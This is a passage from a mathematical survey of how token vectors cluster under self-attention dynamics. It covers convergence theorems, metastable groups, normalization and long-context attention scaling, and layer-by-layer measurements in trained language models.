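Their proof gives only a weak lower bound on the speed of convergence. Once the tokens are close enough to x*, the largest gap 1 − ⟨x_i, x*⟩ shrinks at a rate of at least 1/(2n e^{2β}), which for 100 tokens and β = 5 is about one part in 4.4 million per unit of time. Actual convergence can be much faster. The argument is general because it uses only the fact that attention weights are positive, so Q and K can be any matrices as long as V is the identity.

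Randomly placed tokens always share a hemisphere if there are no more of them than dimensions. Beyond that, a formula by Wendel gives the probability as

2^{−(n−1)} Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} C(n−1, k),

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. In 4,096 dimensions, the probability is 1 for up to 4,096 tokens and exactly one half for 8,192, but less than one in a thousand for 8,500. Real token vectors are not uniformly random, so this is only a rough guide to when the rate applies.

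### The circle and synchronizing oscillators

On a circle, a single angle θ_i describes each token, and the unnormalized equation becomes

dθ_i/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j e^{β cos(θ_i − θ_j)} sin(θ_i − θ_j).

For β = 0, this is the model Kuramoto introduced in 1975 to explain how coupled oscillators synchronize, in the case where they all have the same natural frequency. A cluster of tokens corresponds to a group of synchronized oscillators. In Kuramoto's model, two oscillators attract each other most strongly when they are 90 degrees apart. As β grows, the strongest attraction moves to an angle of about 1/√β radians, or 19 degrees for β = 9, and more distant tokens hardly affect each other.

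Polyanskiy, Rigollet and Yao (2025), in *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle*, proved that almost every starting arrangement of tokens on the circle leads to a single cluster for all β ≥ 0, which completes the theorem for every dimension from 2 up. In an earlier argument, Geshkovski and colleagues showed that neighboring tokens at a stable stationary point are at most about 1/√β apart, with at most one exception. A chain of n tokens then covers at most about n/√β. If that is less than half the circle, the token at the end of the chain is pulled from one side only, so it can be at rest only if all tokens coincide. This argument works only when β is larger than about n². Polyanskiy and colleagues instead summed an estimate over all the gaps between neighbors, and n cancels from the result.

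They also studied negative β, which makes attention favor dissimilar tokens. Tokens on the circle still synchronize down to β = −0.16, so clustering there doesn't require attention to favor similar tokens. Below −2/3, synchronization can fail because three equal groups of tokens at the corners of an equilateral triangle form a stable arrangement.

### The value matrix and the shape of the limit

The identity is a very special choice for V, the matrix that determines what tokens pass on to one another. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, allowed other choices but dropped normalization, so their tokens move freely in space:

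dx_i/dt = Σ_j P_ij V x_j,

where P_ij is the attention weight that token i gives to token j. The vectors typically grow exponentially, so they followed the rescaled vectors z_i = e^{−tV} x_i, which leave out the growth that V would cause by itself.

The limiting shape depends on the eigenvalues of V. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales an eigenvector, a vector whose direction the matrix doesn't change.

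| Value matrix V | Condition on Q and K | Where the tokens go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | QᵀK positive definite | Boundary of a convex polytope, or the origin |
| One largest eigenvalue, positive | ⟨Qφ, Kφ⟩ > 0 for its eigenvector φ | At most three parallel hyperplanes |
| Largest eigenvalue positive and repeated, V acting like a multiple of the identity on its eigenvectors | QᵀK positive definite | A polytope (or its center) in some directions, no restriction in the others |
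| Minus the identity | QᵀK = identity | The origin, without rescaling |

In simulations, the tokens gather at the corners of a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces such as a cube. There are far fewer corners than tokens. Geshkovski and colleagues call the tokens at the corners "leaders" because they attract the rest.

With normalization and V equal to the identity, the tokens would form one cluster instead of several. Without normalization, several clusters form because the token vectors grow. The inner products between the original tokens are e^{2t} times those between the rescaled ones, which has the same effect as an exponentially growing β. Each leader soon attends almost only to itself, and the pull between leaders fades before they can merge.

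The hyperplane result is a weak form of clustering because a hyperplane fixes only one coordinate. In 4,096 dimensions, two tokens on the same hyperplane can still differ in the other 4,095. The result's assumptions are more realistic, though. Some of ALBERT's value matrices meet the eigenvalue condition, as do about 14 percent of random 128 × 128 matrices.

Chen and colleagues extended the energy argument for tokens on the sphere to symmetric matrices V that equal QᵀK. If the three largest eigenvalues are equal and positive, and no other eigenvalue exceeds them in absolute value, the energy has local maxima only where all tokens sit at a single point. The proof requires three equal eigenvalues because it averages over directions, and a trained matrix is unlikely to meet this condition exactly.

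### Causal masking

Models that generate text use causal masking, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Because later tokens can't influence earlier ones, the tokens' motion no longer follows the gradient of a shared energy, and the proof above doesn't apply.

*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) uses the order of the tokens instead. The first token attends only to itself, and if V is the identity, it never moves. The second is pulled toward the first and converges to it unless it starts at exactly the opposite point. The third is pulled by two tokens that are coming together, and so on. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved that, for any Q and K and almost all starting positions, every token converges to the first token's starting position, so in the limit the state contains no information about any other token.

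For other value matrices, Karagodin and colleagues conjecture from simulations that the end state depends on the eigenvalue of V with the largest real part and on its eigenvectors, but not on Q or K. If this eigenvalue is positive and belongs to a single direction, the tokens should end at two opposite points along that direction. If it is positive and repeated, they should again meet at one point, which the first token determines. If it is negative, as in some of ALBERT's attention heads, tokens repel one another and should end up in diffuse clouds. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) concerns the case of two opposite points. If that conjecture is right, tokens in the limit differ only in which of the two points they went to.

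### Positional encoding

With full attention, the equations do not depend on word order. If two tokens swap starting vectors, they also swap trajectories, and nothing else changes. Transformers therefore add information about position. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of this information in a model without normalization or feed-forward blocks. The main question in that model is whether the vectors shrink to zero or grow without bound. The paper proves that they shrink to zero for a class of weights that includes V = −I with QᵀK = I, where I is the identity matrix.

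Absolute positional encoding adds a fixed vector p_i to token i. In the model of Pham and colleagues, this happens at every layer and only shifts the system, so tokens that would have gone to zero go to −p_i instead. Rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to position, had a larger effect in their experiments, though they did not prove a theorem about it. In a simulation, it made token vectors grow instead of shrink. In a pretrained model with normalization and feed-forward blocks removed, vectors also grew faster with rotary encoding than with absolute encoding.

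They also trained language models under constraints that force attention into one regime or the other. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, test perplexity was 33.05 in the shrinking regime, 32.07 in the growing regime and 32.37 without constraints. These differences are small, and the constraints limit what the layers can compute, so this is weak evidence that shrinking itself harms performance. Growth doesn't prevent clustering. In the growing regime, tokens formed a few groups that each moved outward in a common direction, and normalization would place each group near a single point on the sphere.

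### Infinitely many tokens

When there are very many tokens, one can follow their distribution μ over the sphere instead of each token. Every token responds to the others only through this distribution, which is why mathematicians call the model mean-field. In the unnormalized version, the velocity at a point x is

v(x) = P_x(∫ e^{β⟨x, y⟩} y dμ(y)),

and the distribution evolves according to the continuity equation

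∂μ/∂t + div(μv) = 0,

which expresses that tokens move but never appear or disappear.

Over a fixed time, a large number of tokens follows this equation closely. But the standard bound on the discrepancy grows exponentially with time, so the theorem for finitely many tokens doesn't extend to infinitely many. The approximation can also be poor in high dimensions. By one common measure of distance between distributions, the error for n random tokens shrinks only as n^{−1/(d−1)}, so in 4,096 dimensions, halving the error would take 2^{4095} times as many tokens.

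The proof for finitely many tokens also doesn't extend to infinitely many. Chen and colleagues showed that, for d ≥ 3, single points are still the only local maxima of the energy. However, the inequality behind Łojasiewicz's theorem fails in general, and the center-stable manifold theorem has no counterpart that would exclude the saddles. They therefore used a different method to show that if the tokens start with a smooth enough density whose mean is not zero, and β is below a threshold that depends on this density, the distribution contracts to a point at least as fast as e^{−t/100}.

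For large β, tokens on the circle can start in positions from which they never form a single cluster. In one example with β = 100, one third of the tokens start in a narrow group around one point and two thirds in a narrow group around the opposite point. Each group contracts to its own center, and the two clusters remain.

This example shows that some limit on β is necessary, but it relies on exact symmetry. If the centers were not quite opposite, a small pull would remain and the clusters should eventually merge. But the attention factor between opposite groups is e^{−200} times the factor within a group, or about 10^{−87}, so no real network would have enough layers for the clusters to merge.

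More than one cluster is also possible when the number of tokens and the dimension grow together. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) describes a large family of clustered fixed points in this limit, for a model in which tokens don't attend to themselves. This is consistent with the single-cluster theorem, which applies when the number of tokens and the dimension are fixed and time goes to infinity.

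### One fixed layer, repeated forever

The clustering theorems assume infinitely many layers that all share the same weights. ALBERT satisfies the second assumption, and Geshkovski and colleagues observed that its token vectors do move closer together with depth. Most models have different weights in every layer, and the energy argument fails for them because each layer has its own energy, and a step that raises one layer's energy may lower another's. For example, if V alternates between the identity and minus the identity, tokens attract each other in one layer and repel each other in the next, and the two motions nearly cancel when the steps are small.

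The hemisphere argument is more robust. It still works if Q and K change from layer to layer, provided they stay bounded, because the attention weights remain positive. Karagodin and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of their causal theorem. Both results are more vulnerable to changes in the value matrix. In measurements by Jeong and colleagues, its leading direction changed far more between adjacent layers than those of the query and key matrices. The assumption of fixed weights is therefore much less accurate for the value matrix, which matters most to the end state.

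Feed-forward blocks can also work against clustering. A block applies the same function to every token, so it can push apart two tokens whose vectors are close, but not two whose vectors are exactly equal. In the attention equation, tokens that start at different points become equal only in the limit of infinite depth, so at any finite depth a feed-forward block can still enlarge the differences between them.

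If all tokens collapsed into a single cluster, the model would make the same prediction at every position in the text. With causal masking and V equal to the identity, this prediction would depend only on the first token. The output could still be random, because a text generator computes the logits from the last token's vector alone, and one vector can give many candidates similar scores. This differs from the interpretation of Geshkovski and colleagues, who treat the final arrangement of tokens as the probability distribution of the next token, so that a single cluster would leave no randomness.

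A model that predicts text well cannot be in that state. Its varying weights or feed-forward blocks may prevent the collapse, or it may have too few layers to reach it. The last explanation is plausible even for the simplified equation when β is large, because the tokens then form several clusters that last for a very long time before merging.

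## How fast tokens cluster, and what normalization and context length change

Whether a transformer has enough layers for its tokens to merge depends on how fast they cluster, which depends strongly on β. When two tokens, or two equally large groups of tokens, are at a right angle, they approach each other at 2/(e^β + 1) radians per unit of time. This speed is 0.54 at β = 1, 0.00025 at β = 9 and 0.000000004 at β = 20.

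### Groups that form quickly and merge slowly

In simulations, Geshkovski and colleagues saw tokens gather into a few clusters that then hardly moved for a long time. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) proves that such metastable states exist when the tokens start in groups, with each token much closer to its own group than to the others.

The groups first tighten, in a time of order β. Distances within a group shrink exponentially, so by then they are as small as e^{−cβ} for some positive constant c. The groups then persist for a time exponential in β. Rigollet explains this with the interaction energy from the previous section, whose slope sets the tokens' speed. Near a state with several tight groups, the slope is only about e^{−cβ}, so the tokens take a time of about e^{cβ} to leave it. The argument also requires the energy to steer stray trajectories back toward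 such states.

Merging happens one pair at a time. The pull between two groups whose directions have cosine s is proportional to e^{−β(1−s)}. With β = 20, groups 60 degrees apart attract each other about 22,000 times as strongly as groups 90 degrees apart. Rigollet reports a theorem that, in the limit of infinite β, a pair of groups that is closer than every other pair merges while all the other groups stay still.

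The energy therefore rises in steps, staying almost constant between mergers. When the groups are tight and far apart, nearly all the energy comes from pairs of tokens in the same group, and the energy is proportional to the sum of the squares of the groups' shares of the tokens. Four equal groups have 25 percent of the maximum energy. One merger raises this to 37.5 percent, and a second raises it to 50 or 62.5 percent, depending on which groups merge. A single cluster has 100 percent.

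Causal masking doesn't remove this behavior. In a simulation by Karagodin and colleagues, 200 tokens formed seven clusters by time 150, and the clusters had barely moved by time 500. The researchers consider such intermediate states more relevant to real transformers than the final state.

### How many groups form

Most estimates of the number of groups are of order √β, but they come from one-dimensional settings. *Emergence of Meta-Stable Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) analyzes the unnormalized equation for N tokens that start at independent, uniformly random points on a circle. A perfectly even distribution would never change, but random placement leaves irregularities of relative size 1/√N. These are a mixture of waves with different numbers of peaks, each growing exponentially at its own rate.

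A wave with k peaks around the circle grows at the rate k²I_k(β)/β, where I_k is a modified Bessel function. For large β this rate is proportional to k²e^{−k²/(2β)}, which is largest at k = √(2β). The fastest-growing wave has 4 peaks for β = 9 and about 14 for β = 100.

Bruno and colleagues proved that this wave comes to dominate and that its symmetry persists for times of order log N. In simulations, they saw the wave's peaks then contract into k separate clusters, but they did not prove this. The first part of the proof, on how the wave emerges, extends to higher-dimensional spheres.

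The other estimate is based on a resemblance between attention and mean-shift, an older clustering algorithm that moves each data point uphill on a smoothed map of where the points are dense. If tokens do the same, the peaks of the map show where groups will form. For points drawn from a Gaussian distribution on a line, the expected number of peaks is of order √(β log β), provided that β grows with the number of points n at a rate between n^c and n^{2−c} for some small c. This result about peaks is proved, but Rigollet offers the step from peaks to groups of tokens only as an analogy.

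These groups need not last for a time exponential in β, because the exponential lifetimes apply to groups whose separation stays fixed as β grows. If √(2β) groups are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbors are about 4.4/√β radians apart, so they get closer as β grows. The attention factor between neighboring groups is then e^{−π²}, or 0.00005, times the factor within a group, whatever β is. This is still small enough to keep groups apart for far longer than the depth of any current transformer.

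### One equation for all pairs

A simpler model gives exact speeds. Suppose every pair of tokens has the same similarity, ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ = ρ for i ≠ j. By symmetry the similarities stay equal, so one number describes the whole state. For normalized attention with identity weights, the average that token i receives is

A_i = (e^β x_i + e^{βρ} Σ_{m≠i} x_m) / Z, with Z = e^β + (n − 1)e^{βρ}.

Both tokens of a pair move, so ρ changes at twice the rate due to one of them:

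dρ/dt = 2(⟨A_i, x_j⟩ − ρ⟨A_i, x_i⟩).

The first inner product is [ρe^β + e^{βρ}(1 + (n − 2)ρ)]/Z and the second is [e^β + (n − 1)ρe^{βρ}]/Z. The terms with e^β cancel, which leaves

dρ/dt = 2e^{βρ}(1 − ρ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^{βρ}).

Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so ρ = 0 is a natural starting point. There the equation reduces to dρ/dt = 2/(e^β + n − 1). For 32 tokens, the rate is about 0.06 when β = 1 and about 0.00025 when β = 9.

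Clustering speeds up as it proceeds, because e^{βρ} and 1 + (n − 1)ρ both grow with ρ. When the equation is integrated for 32 tokens and β = 9, the similarity takes about 175 units of time to rise from 0 to 0.5, but less than 2 more to reach 0.9. With β = 1, it reaches 0.5 after 1.8 units and 0.9 after 2.9. A large β therefore mainly delays the start. Near ρ = 1, the equation becomes d(1 − ρ)/dt ≈ −2(1 − ρ), which does not depend on β or n. With unnormalized attention, the final rate is 2e^β instead of 2, so a large β makes the last stage extremely fast.

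The model describes random tokens well if the dimension is high. Rigollet shows simulations of 32 randomly placed tokens in 8, 128 and 1,024 dimensions. They record when the similarities between tokens exceed 0.999 for different values of β. As the dimension rises, this boundary becomes sharper and moves closer to the model's prediction. But the model cannot represent separate groups, because all pairs of tokens in it approach each other at the same speed.

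### Where the normalization goes

The equations so far rescale each token vector to length 1 after every step. This corresponds to post-layer normalization, which the original transformer used. GPT and Llama models use pre-layer normalization, in which attention operates on normalized copies of the vectors while the residual stream itself can grow.

To compare the two, Rigollet writes each token as x_i = r_iθ_i, a length times a direction. The attention average A_i depends only on the directions, and in both cases

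dθ_i/dt = (1/s_i) P_{θ_i}(A_i).

With post-layer normalization, s_i = 1, and with pre-layer normalization, s_i = r_i. A longer vector turns more slowly because the same addition changes its direction less.

Once the tokens nearly point the same way, they all receive nearly the same update, a vector of length about 1. With pre-layer normalization, the difference between two token vectors stays about constant while their lengths grow in proportion to t. The angle between them therefore shrinks like 1/t, and 1 − ρ, which is about half the square of the angle, falls like 1/t². With post-layer normalization, rescaling the vectors to length 1 also shrinks the difference between them, so 1 − ρ falls like e^{−2t}.

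If we ignore constant factors, 1 − ρ at t = 5 is 0.000045 with post-layer normalization and 0.04 with pre-layer normalization, which is nearly 900 times as large. It falls to 0.0001 at t = 4.6 with post-layer normalization and at t = 100 with pre-layer normalization. If one layer counts as one unit of time, tokens in a post-normalized model would become nearly identical after about five layers, while tokens in a pre-normalized model would still differ somewhat after dozens.

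Rigollet sees this as support for the practical view that pre-layer normalization makes better use of depth. But if r grows from 1 to 100, an update of the same size turns the token only about a hundredth as far, so late layers can change little unless training makes their updates larger. In the simplified model, the tokens also still eventually collapse into a single cluster under pre-layer normalization.

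### Why long contexts flatten attention

The number of tokens matters because each token's attention weights have a fixed sum, which is spread over the whole context. Suppose β = 9 and every pair of tokens has similarity 0.5. A token's weight on itself is then e^{4.5}, or about 90, times its weight on any other token. This self-weight is 8 percent of the total in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.09 percent in a context of 100,000. In the longer context, every token receives almost the same average, so a single attention step without a residual connection nearly merges them all.

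To counteract this, β can grow with the context length. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, worked out how fast it has to grow in the equal-similarity model. With β = γ log n, the exponential e^β becomes n^γ, and a token's weight on itself divided by its combined weight on all the others is approximately

n^γ / (n · n^{γρ}) = n^{γ(1−ρ) − 1}.

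If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), the exponent is negative and the token's own share w approaches 0 as n grows. If γ is above this threshold, w approaches 1, and at the threshold w is one half.

The output for token i is w times its own vector plus 1 − w times the average of the others. For large n, any two outputs have an inner product of about ρ, and each has a squared length of about ρ + (1 − ρ)w². The similarity between their directions is therefore

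ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)w²).

This tends to 1 when γ is below the threshold and to ρ when γ is above it. At the threshold it is 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ). So one attention layer either merges all directions or barely changes them, except when γ is exactly at the threshold.

For ρ = 0.5 the threshold is γ = 2, and the output similarity there is 0.8. At realistic lengths the change is more gradual than the limit suggests:

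| γ | Own share, 1,000 tokens | Output similarity | Own share, 100,000 tokens | Output similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 15% | 0.98 | 5% | 0.997 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 85% | 0.58 | 95% | 0.53 |

A residual connection weakens the collapse but does not move the threshold. If the layer adds back the token's own vector with length 1, the limiting similarity for ρ = 0.5 is 0.8 in the regime below the threshold, 0.64 at the threshold and 0.5 above it. Below the threshold, a single layer no longer merges the tokens, but repeated layers still draw them together.

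The threshold also affects training, because gradients pass backward through the same attention weights. Chen and colleagues proved that below the threshold, the gradient through the attention step, excluding the residual connection, shrinks to zero on average as n grows. Above the threshold, the gradient's size doesn't depend on n. At the threshold, its mean square is a quarter of the mean square above it.

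The similarities can be exactly equal only if there are at least about as many dimensions as tokens, so Chen and colleagues also let them vary between two bounds, ρ₁ and ρ₂. For γ below 1/(1 − ρ₁), the lowest similarity must rise, and for γ above 1/(1 − ρ₂), attention again leaves the tokens almost unchanged. If similarities range from 0.2 to 0.8, these thresholds are 1.25 and 5. Under further assumptions, they found a regime between the two thresholds in which each token attends mainly to a small set of similar tokens, which is probably the most useful way for attention to behave. In their simulations, which used artificial tokens and one attention layer, the transition was sharp in high dimensions and gradual in low ones.

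### Log n and other scaling rules

Engineers were already using such factors. Alibaba's early Qwen models multiply attention scores by log n / log n_train once the context exceeds the training length n_train. SWAN-GPT, a design for long-context models, also scales attention with log n, as does SSMax, in which each attention head learns its own multiplier. YaRN, a method for extending the context of existing models, applies a logarithmic factor to both queries and keys, so its scores grow like (log n)². *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, also justifies such scaling on the grounds that attention trained on short inputs becomes less focused when inputs are longer.

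Chen and colleagues present their theorem as a justification for both Qwen and YaRN. The argument is weaker for YaRN, because as n grows, its factor of (log n)² eventually exceeds every threshold of the form γ log n, and attention would then have no effect. The two rules differ much less at the context lengths people use than this limit suggests.

Other assumptions about the tokens lead to other rules. If the scores are Gaussian random numbers, the critical β grows only like √(log n). Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, placed the keys at random on a sphere in d dimensions instead, and looked at one fixed query. The softmax gives comparable weight to keys within a distance of about 1/√β of the query. The number of keys in that region is about n · β^{−(d−1)/2}, and setting it to 1 gives

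β ≈ n^{2/(d−1)}.

Well below this critical value, attention spreads over more and more keys as n grows. Near it, a few keys share most of the weight, and well above it, the nearest key gets all the weight. Below the critical value, as long as β still grows with n, each token averages only over its neighborhood and moves a short way toward denser regions, whereas in the equal-similarity model the tokens collapse totally.

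Under this rule, how much the critical β rises with context length depends strongly on dimension. When the context grows from 1,000 to a million tokens, the critical β rises by a factor of about 32 in 5 dimensions but by only 11 percent in 129. Under the log n rule, it doubles. Bruno and colleagues note that the relevant dimension is that of the region the keys occupy near the query, which may be much smaller than the number of components in the vectors.

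Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, account for the different rules by counting competitors. Let N(g) be the number of tokens whose score is within g of the highest score, including the highest itself. Tokens at a gap g each have e^{−βg} times the top weight, so together they can rival the top token as long as N(g)e^{−βg} is at least about 1. The critical scale is therefore

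Λ = max over g > 0 of log N(g) / g.

In the equal-similarity model every competitor has the same gap, 1 − ρ, so Λ = log n/(1 − ρ), the threshold that Chen and colleagues found. Other arrangements of scores give other growth rates. Hayase and Karakida take the scores as given, so their theory does not predict which arrangement a trained model will have.

### Tests in trained models

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, measured how many tokens attention needs. At every layer, head and position, they kept only the K largest attention weights and set the rest to zero. They then looked for the smallest K that raised the model's prediction loss by no more than 5 percent. To isolate the effect of context length, they always scored the same 128 final tokens and varied how much text came before them. On web text, they found these values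 of K:

| Model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 17 | 32 | 57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 31 | 43 | 78 |
| Gemma-7B | 76 | 150 | 280 | 504 |

Attention that always focused on a fixed number of tokens would need no increase, and attention spread evenly over the context would need about eight times as many. The measured increase, including results on Wikipedia text, was between 4.1 and 6.6 times. So attention in these models spreads out as the context grows, but somewhat more slowly than the context itself.

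Longer texts also contain more useful information, which could explain part of the increase. Mudarisov and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the answer to a question depended on one supporting fact, and surrounded that fact with up to about 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. In all four models they tested, the fact's tokens fell in the attention ranking and received less total weight, and the loss on the answer rose. This happened because there were many more irrelevant tokens, which is the mechanism in the theory, even though any single one became less likely to outrank a token of the supporting fact.

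The values of K overstate how many tokens carry needed information, because deleting attention weights also reduces their total. When Mudarisov and colleagues rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one, the required number of tokens often fell substantially. Their results support the claim that long contexts flatten attention. But they measured attention weights and prediction loss, not the distances between token vectors, so we don't know from these results whether flatter attention makes the vectors of a trained model cluster faster.

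Hayase and Karakida tested the scaling rules on Qwen-7B-Chat. They ran it on books and scientific papers longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens, and multiplied its attention scores by (log n / log 8,192)^ξ for different exponents ξ. Qwen's own rule uses ξ = 1. The model predicted the text best with ξ = 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and ξ = 2 at 32,768. They also trained a GPT-2-sized model with a separate learnable β for each context length up to 1,024. The learned values grew with an exponent of only about 0.35 to 0.5.

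The counting theory predicted these exponents reasonably well. From the attention scores alone, Hayase and Karakida estimated exponents of about 2.3 and 1.75 for Qwen at the two lengths, and 0.5 to 0.7 for the smaller model. Every estimate is on the correct side of 1, although the Qwen estimates use only four or five documents per collection. The rules differ only modestly in practice at these lengths. At 32,768 tokens, ξ = 1 sharpens attention by 15 percent and ξ = 2 by 33 percent.

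## What trained networks do from layer to layer

The clustering theorems apply to layers that all share the same simple weights. To see whether tokens also cluster in a trained model, one can run a text through it and compute the cosine between every pair of token vectors at each layer. If the tokens cluster, more of these cosines will be close to 1 at later layers.

### Clustering in a model that reuses its weights

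Geshkovski and colleagues made histograms of these cosines for ALBERT XLarge v2, using one paragraph from a random Wikipedia article. The share of pairs with a cosine near 1 kept growing up to the 24th and last layer. When they doubled the number of layers to 48, the clustering became stronger.

ALBERT is a favorable case for the theory because it uses the same weights in every layer, which is also why its depth could be doubled without further training. It also lets every token attend to every other, as the theorem assumes. But it has feed-forward blocks, several attention heads and trained matrices, so its tokens cluster under more realistic conditions than the theorem covers.

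One paragraph is little evidence, and the cosines could also be high because a feed-forward block adds the same vector to every token, rather than because tokens attract one another through attention. For example, two tokens have a cosine of 0.9 if they share a component of length 3 and their remaining components have length 1 and are perpendicular to it and to each other. The histograms do not separate the two effects.

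### Training can move tokens out of the cluster

Since a complete collapse would ruin a model's predictions, training should work against it. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, studied where in the network it does so. Their tokens move on a sphere according to

dx_i = P_{x_i}( (1/N) Σ_j e^{⟨x_i, Ax_j⟩} Ax_j + W_t σ(x_i) ) dt + √(2ε) dB_i.

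The first term is attention with a fixed matrix A, which serves as both QᵀK and V. The second is a feed-forward block in which σ is a fixed function and training changes only the weights W_t at each depth t. The last term is random noise of strength ε. Training minimizes

J(W) = ℓ(μ_T) + (λ/2) ∫₀ᵀ |W_t|² dt,

where μ_T is the distribution of tokens at the final depth T and ℓ is the loss. The integral is a penalty on large weights, similar to the weight decay that engineers use in practice.

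Without the feed-forward block, tokens that start near one end of A's leading eigenvector gather there and stay. Let Δ(t) be the difference between the energy at depth t and the energy of this clustered state. Isobe and colleagues proved that for the best possible weights,

Δ(t) ≤ C(e^{−at} + e^{−a(T−t)}),

where C and a do not depend on T. The tokens therefore cluster in the early layers, stay clustered through the middle and can leave only near the end. Control theorists call this a turnpike, because a driver on a long trip likewise spends most of it on the highway, whatever the start and destination.

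The mechanism is easiest to see with a single number m, the displacement from the clustered state. Suppose attention shrinks m at a rate r and the feed-forward block pushes it with strength w, so that dm/dt = −rm + w. A push at depth t changes the final displacement by a factor of only e^{−r(T−t)}, because attention undoes most of it on the way. With r = 0.25, a push 20 units before the end keeps 0.7 percent of its effect. The penalty is the same at every depth, so early pushes cost as much as late ones and achieve far less. If the loss is (m(T) − b)²/2 for some target b, the best choice is

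w(t) = (b − m(T)) e^{−r(T−t)} / λ,

which is almost zero until close to the end.

Isobe and colleagues solve an equation of this kind exactly for weak attention. In that case noise keeps the tokens from clustering, and they stay evenly spread through the middle layers. The long middle phase therefore occurs at whatever stable state the untrained part of the layer produces, whether or not the tokens cluster.

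The theorem has strong assumptions. A must be positive definite with a single largest eigenvalue, the tokens must start with a bias toward one of the two clustered states, and the loss must vary little compared with the penalty. The noise must be small but nonzero, and the network must be deep enough. Training must also find the best weights, although a separate result shows that even one gradient descent step from a clustered state can produce an escape that grows exponentially toward the last layer. The depth assumption is a particular concern for real models because adding layers makes their updates smaller and may hardly increase T.

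To test the picture numerically, they simulated 64 tokens on a circle, usually with T = 80. All 20 runs at the standard setting had the three phases, and the middle phase lengthened with depth while the other two changed much less:

| Total depth T | Length of first phase | Length of middle phase | Length of last phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2.7 | 32.0 | 5.3 |
| 80 | 2.7 | 71.2 | 6.2 |
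| 120 | 2.7 | 109.7 | 7.6 |

The pattern also appeared without noise, a case the theorem doesn't cover, but it didn't appear at ε = 0.1. When tokens started at random positions over the whole circle, 13 of 20 runs settled into a single cluster, and 11 of those 13 showed all three phases.

The tokens' behavior at the end depends on the loss. When the loss rewarded pointing in a new direction, they turned together by about 89 degrees and stayed close to one another. They spread out only when the loss rewarded predicting a variety of words. "Escape" here therefore means leaving the state that attention pulls the tokens toward, and they may still form a cluster afterwards.

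The main simulations used no penalty, and 20 further runs with a small penalty gave nearly the same result. These results therefore support the three phases but not the role of the penalty. The greater effect of late pushes may be enough to produce the pattern.

Isobe and colleagues made no measurements on pretrained models. They point out that researchers can remove many middle layers from these models with little damage, and that changes to the first and last layers do the most harm. This fits their account, but a model whose middle layers make many small, similar corrections would behave the same way.

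### Correlation and acceleration in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 components per token. For each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they recorded the last token's vector before every attention step and every feed-forward step, which gives 64 sublayers. They call each component a unit, as in neuroscience.

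A unit's values at successive sublayers had a correlation above 0.8 across passages, even in the earliest layers, and the correlation rose with depth. The researchers found this surprising because the residual stream has no preferred set of coordinates, although continuity doesn't require one. Each sublayer adds its update to the existing vector, so values carry over in any coordinates. If the updates were independent of the current values and had half their standard deviation, the correlation would be 0.89.

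The distance the vector moves per sublayer also increased, most steeply in the last third of the network. The cosine between successive vectors rose, so the vector's direction changed less and less. Both follow if the vector grows faster than its updates, as in the simplified model of pre-layer normalization. The term "acceleration" is therefore correct for the distances but not for the changes in direction.

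### Rotations and the shuffled control

Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each unit's value against its gradient (its rate of change across sublayers). The curves formed loops. By adding up the changes in each curve's direction, they counted an average of 10.74 rotations per unit, compared with about 0 when they shuffled the order of the layers. They describe the loops as resembling unstable periodic orbits, which are cycles that nearby trajectories move away from.

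In a plot of any quantity against its rate of change, the path tends to rotate. The point moves right through the upper half of the plot while the quantity rises, and left through the lower half while it falls. Every rise and fall therefore produces a clockwise loop, whether or not the system has a periodic orbit.

We can calculate how much rotation pure chance would produce. Let d_l be the change in a unit's value at step l, and suppose these changes are independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance. With central differences, the usual numerical method for gradients, the curve moves in the direction

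(d_l, (d_{l+1} − d_{l−1})/2).

Counting how often this direction crosses the vertical axis each way gives an average of 1/(4√2), or about 0.18, clockwise rotations per step. Over 64 sublayers that is about 11 rotations, almost exactly the measured number, whereas forward differences would give about 8. The assumption of random steps is fairly realistic, since Liu and colleagues found that successive updates in language models point in nearly unrelated directions.

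The shuffle is therefore not a sufficient control. If it reorders the points of the plot, the average turn is zero for any data, because each order has a reverse that turns by the opposite amount. A better control would shuffle the steps d_l, add them up again and recompute the gradients. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem, and *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026), for example, tests whether rotations are a byproduct of the tuning and smoothness of neurons.

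### Return after a disturbance

To see whether the state returns after a disturbance, Fernando and Guitchounts found the two principal components of their data, the two perpendicular directions in which the vectors vary most. They laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane these directions span. For each point, they replaced the model's activations at a chosen layer with the corresponding vector and followed the path over the next 12 sublayers. They used only one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

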